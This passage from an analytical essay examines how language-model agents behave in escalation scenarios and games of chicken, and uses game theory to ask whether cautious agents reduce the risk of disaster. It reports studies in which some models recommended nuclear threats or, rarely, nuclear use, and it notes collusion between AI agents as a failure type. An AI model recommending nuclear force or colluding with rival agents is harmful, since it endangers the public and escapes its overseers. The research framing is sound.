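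In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

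These rates look much lower than Payne's partly because he counts every game in which a model crossed a threshold at least once. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of its turns would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games.

The models often answered the same prompt differently from run to run. On average, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek had the second-highest rate of nuclear threats, but 78% of its nuclear answers were to prompts that it also gave non-nuclear answers to in other runs. Such a model may look bold mainly because it is inconsistent, and a rival could learn little about it from a single test.

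The models' answers depended more on which state they were advising than on whether the prompt said its survival was in danger. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model was advising North Korea and about 10% when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't treat this as proof of bias, because some states' real policies involve threatening nuclear use earlier than others do. To some prompts, they added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

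The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

A model that was cautious in a crisis wasn't always cooperative in other scenarios. Claude was among the least forceful in the escalation scenarios, but it rejected cooperation on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

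### Language models playing chicken

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had every pair of ten freely downloadable models play a one-round game of chicken 300 times. They then rescaled the payoffs to run from 0 to 100. Crashes hurt both players, a pattern clearest in three models from IBM's Granite family.

| Model | How often it went straight | Average score |
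|---|---|---|
| **Granite 3B** | never | 87.5 |
| **Granite 30B** | never | 87.3 |
| **Granite 8B** | 96% | 69.6 |

The two models that never went straight had the highest scores of all ten, and Granite 8B, the bold model, had the lowest. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Granite 8B is larger than one of the two cautious models and smaller than the other.

One would expect scores like these if crashes carry a large penalty and too many opponents go straight. In the version of chicken that Waldner and colleagues used, a win is worth 1, a draw 0, giving way −1 and a crash −10. If those payoffs are rescaled so that a crash counts as 0 and a win as 100, and a third of opponents go straight, a model that always swerves averages about 88 and one that always goes straight about 67. Going straight scores higher than swerving only if fewer than a tenth of opponents do it. Copying the highest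 scorers would therefore spread caution only until the share going straight fell to a tenth.

Mammadli and colleagues also tested methods for choosing which model to send into each round. In most games, the best method was a simple learning rule that came to favour models with good past results, counting both payoffs and running costs. In chicken it averaged 87.4 over 300 rounds, about as much as the models that never went straight. Choosing by results therefore didn't lead to bold play here. However, the models saw only the current round, so none could frighten opponents into swerving by gaining a reputation for going straight.

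*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests models on safety scenarios based on games, also finds that they are often cautious in chicken. Both players cooperated in 77% of its chicken scenarios, compared with 47% of its prisoner's dilemmas, probably because mutual defection is catastrophic in chicken. Models that defected in the prisoner's dilemma showed some tendency to defect in chicken too.

### Selecting models by their results

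Payne's tournament had only six games between each pair of models, far too few to measure how strongly selection would favour one of them. It would take about 200 games to reliably distinguish a model that wins 60% of the time from one that wins half the time. In Mammadli and colleagues' experiments, the number of detectable differences levelled off only after about 150 repetitions of each match-up. Neither study simulated selection by copying the more successful models.

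Researchers have tried this in other games. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents decided how much to give to one another. The more successful half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. But a model may lean towards cooperation or selfishness whenever it writes a new strategy, which could produce the same trend on its own. The market study therefore includes a comparison without selection.

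*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly in hostile populations. These results may not carry over to chicken, because retaliating against a defector causes the crash there, while in a prisoner's dilemma it is better than being exploited.

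A closer parallel comes from *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which studies shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. As in chicken, each player would like the others to make the sacrifice that avoids disaster.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models and found little sign that their payments depended on the risk. Four of them paid about an equal share of the target at every risk above zero, and four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only cost them money. Several could correctly identify which strategy earned more at a given level of risk, but their payments hardly changed, so a model that looks cautious in such a game may just be following a fixed pattern.

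The researchers then calculated which models would spread if agents tended to copy others that earned more. In a population of six agents, all playing in the same game, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups missed the target more often. In larger populations, whose members met at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high.

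An example shows why population size matters. If one player pays 10 and the other five pay 22 each, the pool reaches 120, and the one who paid least keeps 30 while the others keep 18. But if all six pay 10 and the risk of catastrophe is 90%, each keeps 3 on average, compared with 20 in a group that pays fair shares. In a large population, agents that pay too little are sometimes grouped together, and these losses lower their average payoff. When the whole population is one group, all members face the same catastrophe, so whoever pays least still comes out ahead.

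This calculation only covers selection among finished models whose behaviour stays fixed. The researchers didn't train any of the models on the game. A developer that trained agents on the results of repeated standoffs could change how they behave, and the models' present behaviour is weak evidence of what such training would produce.

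## Whether one side's caution lowers the chance of disaster

In Huynh and colleagues' shared-risk game, whoever contributed least did best, because the others contributed enough to prevent the catastrophe. A developer that makes its agents cautious may be in the same position as the players who contributed more. Once its rivals notice that its agents give way, they stop giving way themselves and, expecting to win, start more disputes with it. The developer loses money until a bolder competitor replaces it, and dangerous standoffs become as common as before. If this is right, caution is worth adopting only if every developer adopts it.

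Models of bargaining and selection give some support to each step of the argument. However, an agent that always gives way loses every dispute but never crashes, so exploitation alone doesn't make a crash more likely. The argument therefore depends on its later steps, which work differently for a single pair of players than for a whole population.

### One cautious agent in a single pair

When two bold agents, A and B, play the mixed equilibrium of the running game, they crash in 1/9 of their matches, or 11.1%. If A becomes cautious, A still goes straight one time in three, but B now does so only one time in five. The chance of a crash falls to 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15, or 6.7%. If B becomes cautious too, A also goes straight only one time in five, and the chance falls to 1/25, or 4%. The first agent's caution accounts for more than half of the total reduction.

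The more A fears losses, the less often the two agents crash. If A multiplies losses by k, it values going straight at 3(1 − q) − 4kq and swerving at 1 − q, where q is the probability that B goes straight. These are equal when q is 1/(1 + 2k). With k = 4, B goes straight one time in nine, and a bold B and this very cautious A crash in 1/27 of their matches, or 3.7%, slightly less often than two agents that both count losses double. B's own payoffs don't appear in the formula for q. Engelmann and Steiner note that this sets their model apart from earlier ones, in which the opponent reacts to an expected change in the player's behaviour.

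Players may never reach the mixed equilibrium, but a lone cautious agent looks even safer under the main alternatives. In one, B hasn't noticed A's caution and still goes straight a third of the time. In the other, B has noticed, and risk dominance determines which equilibrium they play. A always swerves in both cases, so they never crash.

Under risk dominance, a second cautious agent makes a crash more likely. When one agent is bold and the other cautious, both can tell from that difference who will yield. Two cautious agents have no such difference to go by, so they fall back on the mixed equilibrium and crash in 4% of their matches.

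The same thing happens with learners that try to shape each other's behaviour. In the earlier calculation with a look-ahead rate of 0.05, two cautious agents that were both going straight kept going, because each expected the other to back down. If only one agent is cautious, its incentive to keep going straight is −2.7, so it backs down, while the bold agent's incentive is +1.9, so it keeps going.

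In brinkmanship, the side with the lower critical risk limits the danger for both. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% in the first round and rises by 10 percentage points each round. Each agent holds on as long as the next round's danger is below its critical risk, hoping that the other will then give way. Two bold agents, each with a critical risk of 43%, hold on for four rounds and run a 70% total chance of disaster (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). A cautious agent, with a critical risk of 27%, gives way after two rounds, which keeps the total chance to 28% whether the other agent is bold or cautious. If the agents knew each other's critical risks, the more cautious one would back down at once, as in Powell's model, and there would be no danger.

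| Chance of disaster | Two bold agents | One of each | Two cautious agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed equilibrium** | 11.1% | 6.7% | 4% |
| **Risk dominance settles unequal pairs** | 11.1% | 0% | 4% |
| **Risk rises each round** | 70% | 28% | 28% |

In all three cases, an agent facing a bold opponent lowers the chance of disaster by being cautious. If the opponent is cautious too, the chance falls further only in the mixed equilibrium.

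### A population that adapts

The claim that only joint caution helps is much stronger when agents meet at random in a large population and can't see each other's attitudes. If everyone is bold, agents go straight a third of the time and 1/9 of matches end in disaster. Suppose half become cautious and always swerve. If the bold half carried on as before, agents would go straight only a sixth of the time overall, and 1/36 of matches would end in disaster. But a bold agent would then earn 1.83 by going straight and 0.83 by swerving. The bold agents therefore go straight more often, until they do so two thirds of the time. The overall rate is then one third again, and 1/9 of matches end in disaster, as before.

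Bold agents can make up for the others' caution in this way as long as they are at least a third of the population. When their share, b, is between a fifth and a third, they go straight every time and the cautious agents always swerve, so the overall rate of going straight is b and the chance of disaster is b². When b is below a fifth, going straight becomes attractive to the cautious agents too, and they do it just often enough to keep the overall rate at a fifth, so the chance of disaster stays at 1/25.

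| Cautious share | Overall rate of going straight | Chance of disaster | Bold agent's payoff | Cautious agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 33% | 11.1% | 0.67 | – |
| **50%** | 33% | 11.1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **67%** | 33% | 11.1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **75%** | 25% | 6.3% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| **80%** | 20% | 4% | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| **90%** | 20% | 4% | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| **100%** | 20% | 4% | – | 0.96 |

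The last two columns show why the improvement doesn't last. Bold agents earn more than cautious ones whenever they make up less than a third of the population, so they spread until their share returns to a third and the chance of disaster returns to 1/9.

Making a cautious minority more cautious doesn't help either. In a single pair, one agent that gave losses four times their weight was enough to bring the chance of disaster below 4%. But in the population, such an agent would swerve exactly as often as an ordinary cautious agent until two thirds of agents were cautious.

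Caution still protects the agents that have it. When half the population is cautious, a bold agent crashes in 2/9 of its matches, always against another bold agent. This protection is of little use if a crash also harms bystanders, as a nuclear war would.

Even here, the chance of disaster falls by the full amount if four fifths of the agents are cautious. A single developer that ran that many agents could therefore achieve the reduction alone, but its rivals' bold agents would then earn twice as much as its own.

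The two-thirds threshold comes from the simultaneous game. In the earlier standoff, where the risk of a crash builds slowly and attitudes are hidden, the chance of disaster starts to fall as soon as a few agents become cautious. It drops from 27% when all agents are bold to about 23% when a fifth are cautious, 18% when half are, and 16% when all are. A cautious agent gives way early whatever the bold ones do, so its matches end before much risk has built up. But bold agents earn more than cautious ones whatever the share of cautious agents, so selection would undo this reduction in risk as well.

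Whether rival firms resemble a pair or a population depends on whom their agents meet. In the running game, the agents of two firms start to separate into those that go straight and those that swerve once they meet the other firm's agents more than half the time. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017) studied hawk-dove games in which players meet members of both their own population and another, and allowed for players who make errors. Compared with standard theory, they predicted less hawkish play when most encounters were within a single population and less complete separation when most were between two. They found both effects in their data.

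The first effect may not carry over to the running game. Errors pull choices towards an even split, so they would raise the rate of going straight, which is only a third in equilibrium. Incomplete separation matters more here. If one firm's agents go straight 90% of the time and the other's swerve 90% of the time, 9% of matches still end in disaster, not much less than the 11.1% for two bold agents.

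### More frequent challenges

The analysis so far holds the number of disputes fixed. If A's caution makes each dispute half as dangerous but B starts three times as many, disasters become more common. Scholars of nuclear strategy call a similar worry the stability–instability paradox, in which states that feel safe from all-out war become more willing to start smaller conflicts.

Suppose B, a bold agent, has many chances to start a dispute with A. Starting one would reduce B's payoff by an amount between 0 and 3, with all amounts equally likely, and B does so if it expects to gain more than that amount from the dispute. In the mixed equilibrium, B gains 0.67 on average whether A is bold or cautious, so it starts 22% of the disputes it could start. A's caution doesn't lead B to start more disputes in this case, so the full reduction in danger remains.

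If A reliably gives way, B expects a payoff of 3 from every dispute and takes nearly every opportunity for one, about 4.5 times as many as before. These disputes are harmless as long as A swerves. But if A failed to swerve in more than about 2.6% of them, because of a fault or a misunderstanding, the extra disputes would cause more disasters than two bold agents would.

Joint caution can also attract disputes, because two cautious agents average 0.96 from a dispute, while two bold agents average only 0.67. But disputes would have to become 2.8 times as frequent to cancel the fall in danger per dispute from 1/9 to 1/25, and such a modest rise in payoff seems unlikely to produce that many.

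Making a crash less harmful is more likely to backfire. If each player loses 2 in a crash instead of 4, bold agents go straight half the time and crash in 25% of their matches. Each agent's average loss from crashes rises from 0.44 to 0.5 per match, even though every crash does half the damage. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty and adaptive strategy* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding from shared-risk games, in which cooperation evolves more easily when the risk of loss is high and collapses when it is low. Those games involve contributing to a common effort, so they are only an analogy for a standoff.

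### When the safe move is to strike first

In chicken, one agent with a worst-case objective is enough to prevent a crash. Such an agent chooses the action whose worst possible result is least bad. That action is swerving, because its worst result is 0, while the worst result of going straight is −4. If both agents have this objective, both swerve and get 1 each. If only one does, it swerves and the other can get 3 by going straight.

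Cautious objectives raise the chance of disaster when waiting is the dangerous choice. In the example used to illustrate Ellsberg's critical risk, peace was worth 0 to a superpower, attacking first −20 and being attacked first −100. Suppose also that each gets −60 if both attack at once. The worst result of waiting is then −100 and the worst result of attacking is −60, so a leader with a worst-case objective attacks. If both leaders have this objective, war is certain, although both prefer peace and neither would gain by attacking if the other waited.

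A risk-neutral leader in this game waits as long as the chance of an enemy attack seems to be below a third. (The limit was 20% in the earlier example because it assumed that a leader who attacked first would lose only 20 even if the enemy was about to attack.) The cautious agent in the running example also has a limit of a third, because it doubles every loss and no outcome here is a gain, so the comparison is unchanged. The limit is lower for a leader who finds large losses disproportionately worse. If the leader counts each loss as its square, so that losing 100 is 25 times as bad as losing 20, the limit is about 6%. Ordinary risk aversion can therefore be dangerous here too, and the worst-case objective is its most extreme form.

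Two leaders with a limit of 6% also have more reason to fear each other than two with a limit of a third. Each knows that a slight suspicion could make the other attack, which gives each more reason to be suspicious. Such a crisis is harder to calm when both sides are cautious.

Distrust of one's own estimates has a similar effect. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) analyses players who are unsure how altruistic their opponents are. A player who wants a decision that holds up even if her estimate is wrong acts as though opponents were less altruistic than she believes. This can undo cooperation that her original estimate would have supported. In the first-strike example, a leader who thinks the chance of attack is 20% should wait, but will attack if she guards against error by acting as though the chance were 40%.

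Ellsberg saw weapons that can survive a surprise attack as a way to raise the critical risk, but they wouldn't reassure a leader with a strict worst-case objective. Such a leader ignores probabilities and still attacks if the worst result of attacking is even slightly better than the worst result of waiting. Training agents to avoid the worst case therefore isn't enough to make them safe. The developer also has to know whether they will face standoffs like chicken or crises in which acting first is safer.

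### Assigning roles by a shared signal

Joint caution leaves a 4% chance of disaster because two cautious agents still have to guess who will yield. If a coin toss that both can see decides this instead, they never crash and each gets an average payoff of 1.5. The mathematician Robert Aumann generalised this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. A device picks a combination of moves at random and shows each player its own move, and the result is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. A traffic light is an everyday example.

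The device could also tell both agents to swerve some of the time. Suppose it tells A to go straight and B to swerve with probability a, does the reverse with probability a, and otherwise tells both to swerve. An agent told to swerve then faces an opponent who has been told to go straight with probability a/(1 − a). A bold agent obeys if this probability is at least 1/3, which requires a ≥ 1/4. A cautious agent obeys if it is at least 1/5, which requires a ≥ 1/6. Each agent's average payoff is 1 + a, which is highest at a = 1/2, the coin toss.

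The coin toss works whatever the agents' attitudes to risk, as long as they mind crashing at all. An agent told to swerve is certain that the other is going straight, so it must choose between swerving, which pays 0, and a certain crash. Even an agent that counts losses at a tenth of their value prefers to swerve. Developers therefore don't have to agree on how cautious agents should be, or inspect one another's agents to check how cautious they are.

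Selection also protects this arrangement, but it doesn't protect caution. In a population that follows the signal, a newcomer that always goes straight wins half its matches and crashes in the other half, averaging −0.5. One that always swerves averages 0.5. Both do much worse than the followers, who average 1.5. In a population of cautious agents, by contrast, a bold newcomer averages 1.6, while the cautious agents average 0.96.

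A newcomer can exploit agents that follow the signal if it can show in advance that it will go straight whatever the signal says. A follower then does best to swerve, and the newcomer wins 3 every time. Both sides must also read the signal correctly. If each misreads it 1% of the time, they crash in about 1% of matches, and with an error rate above about 4.2% they would crash more often than two cautious agents without a signal. The stakes must also be similar from one dispute to the next, because a government that would accept a coin toss over fishing rights wouldn't accept one over its survival.

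### Risk aversion and shared payoffs

Armas, Merbis and colleagues (2024), in *Risk aversion can promote cooperation*, find conditions under which caution supports cooperation in a population. In their model, cooperators and defectors meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a hawk-dove game. Each agent tries to maximize the minimum payoff it can count on with a given confidence, such as 90%, within a limited time. This is broader than the usual risk aversion, because the agent prefers even an almost certain payoff to a gamble with a higher average.

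Whether risk aversion leads agents to cooperate depends on whether they share what they earn. Armas and colleagues consider three cases: cooperators and defectors each share within their own group, only cooperators share, or nobody shares. Risk aversion produces cooperation in the first two cases, even with only two cooperators and one defector. In the third, it doesn't, even when agents are just as risk-averse.

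The payoffs in one of their prisoner's dilemma examples show why. Two cooperators get 0.8 each, two defectors get 0.2 each, and a defector gets 1 from a cooperator, who gets nothing. Suppose ten agents each play 1.8 games on average. A lone defector among nine cooperators averages 1.8, while each agent would average 1.44 if all ten cooperated. But the defector has a 17% chance of not playing at all, so it can't be 90% sure of getting anything. Ten cooperators who pool their earnings can each be 90% sure of at least 0.8. A sufficiently risk-averse defector would therefore switch to cooperating. Without sharing, a cooperator would have the same 17% chance of getting nothing, so switching wouldn't make the defector any safer.

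The effect is temporary in this example because luck evens out over many games. After each player has played roughly 15 to 20 games, the defector can count on a higher minimum payoff than the cooperators can. Armas and colleagues prove that universal defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma when agents care only about their long-run average payoff.

In other models, too, risk aversion needs to be combined with another mechanism. Nakamura, in *Rare Third-Party Punishment Promotes Cooperation in Risk-Averse Social Learning Dynamics*, finds that risk-averse agents can maintain cooperation even if outsiders rarely punish those who break the rules. *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (2026) models agents who interact only with their neighbours, face uncertain punishment and differ in their attitudes to risk. Cooperation can evolve in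 some cases where it would fail without the uncertainty and risk preferences.

Sharing would reduce the danger in chicken even among bold agents. If two developers split the proceeds of every standoff, neither cares which agent wins. Each developer gets 1.5 when one agent goes straight and the other swerves, 1 when both swerve and −4 when they crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent goes straight one time in twelve, and they crash in 1 of 144 matches, or 0.7%, compared with 4% for two cautious agents that don't share. But rival companies that pooled their gains might attract the attention of competition authorities. In their survey of multi-agent risks, Hammond and colleagues treat collusion between AI agents in markets as a distinct type of failure.

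### What could hold joint caution in place

If developers agreed to field only cautious agents, each would have a reason to break the agreement. When agents can't see each other's attitudes to risk, the first developer to switch to bold agents would raise its average payoff from 0.96 to 1.6 per match. Starting with nearly all agents cautious doesn't help, because selection raises the bold share to one third from any mix where it is smaller.

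In some shared-risk games, an early push for joint caution could have a lasting effect. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) analyses a population in which the level of cooperation, its cost and the risk of collective failure all affect one another. The worst outcome, in which nobody cooperates and both the risk and the cost are at their highest, is stable. Some outcomes with cooperation are also stable, and which outcome the population reaches depends on the starting levels of cooperation, cost and risk.

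Penalties can create a similar tipping point in chicken. Suppose inspectors sometimes detect and fine developers that field bold agents, and the fine averages 0.7 per match. If fewer than about 9% of agents are bold, bold agents do worse than cautious ones and die out. Above that share, they spread until they make up about 22% of the population, where the chance of disaster is 4.7%. An average fine of 0.4 also helps, limiting the bold share to about 27% and the chance of disaster to 7.1%. An average fine above 0.8 makes caution the better choice whatever the share of bold agents.

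If inspectors examine only one match in twenty, an average fine of 0.8 per match requires a fine of 16, four times what a developer loses in a crash. For a developer that counted the fine double, 8 would be enough, which fits Nakamura's finding that rare punishment can be enough for the risk-averse. The relevant caution is the developer's, because the developer decides which agent to release. A company close to bankruptcy might ignore any fine it couldn't pay.

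Tests that verify whether a developer has kept its promise also show rivals which agents will swerve. When attitudes are visible and risk dominance settles unequal matches, switching to a bold agent against a cautious rival gains 2.04 per match instead of 0.64. Publishing the results without penalising violations could therefore make the agreement harder to keep. It would be better for an inspector to confirm that an agent met the standard without revealing the details to competitors. Hammond and colleagues include privacy-preserving monitoring among their directions for research on commitment and trust, along with institutions, limits on agents' power to commit themselves, and ways for agents to inspect or simulate each other. Some of these research proposals conflict, since agents that can simulate each other can also identify those that will yield.

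An alternative is to penalise conduct, which doesn't require measuring an agent's attitude to risk. A charge of 0.4 each time an agent goes straight lowers the rate among bold agents from 33% to 27%, as does the average fine of 0.4 on bold agents. The charge would also deal with operators that make their agents bolder after an inspection. But someone would have to decide what counts as going straight, and in a real dispute each side usually says the other should have given way.

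Developers could also agree that a standard takes effect only once enough of them have signed, so that none gives anything up before enough others have joined. In the running game, a standard that covers less than two thirds of agents doesn't lower the chance of disaster, while one that covers four fifths achieves as much as universal adoption would. The right threshold would depend on the stakes and on how bold the remaining agents were, and inspectors couldn't find it by testing each agent alone. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers currently build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact.
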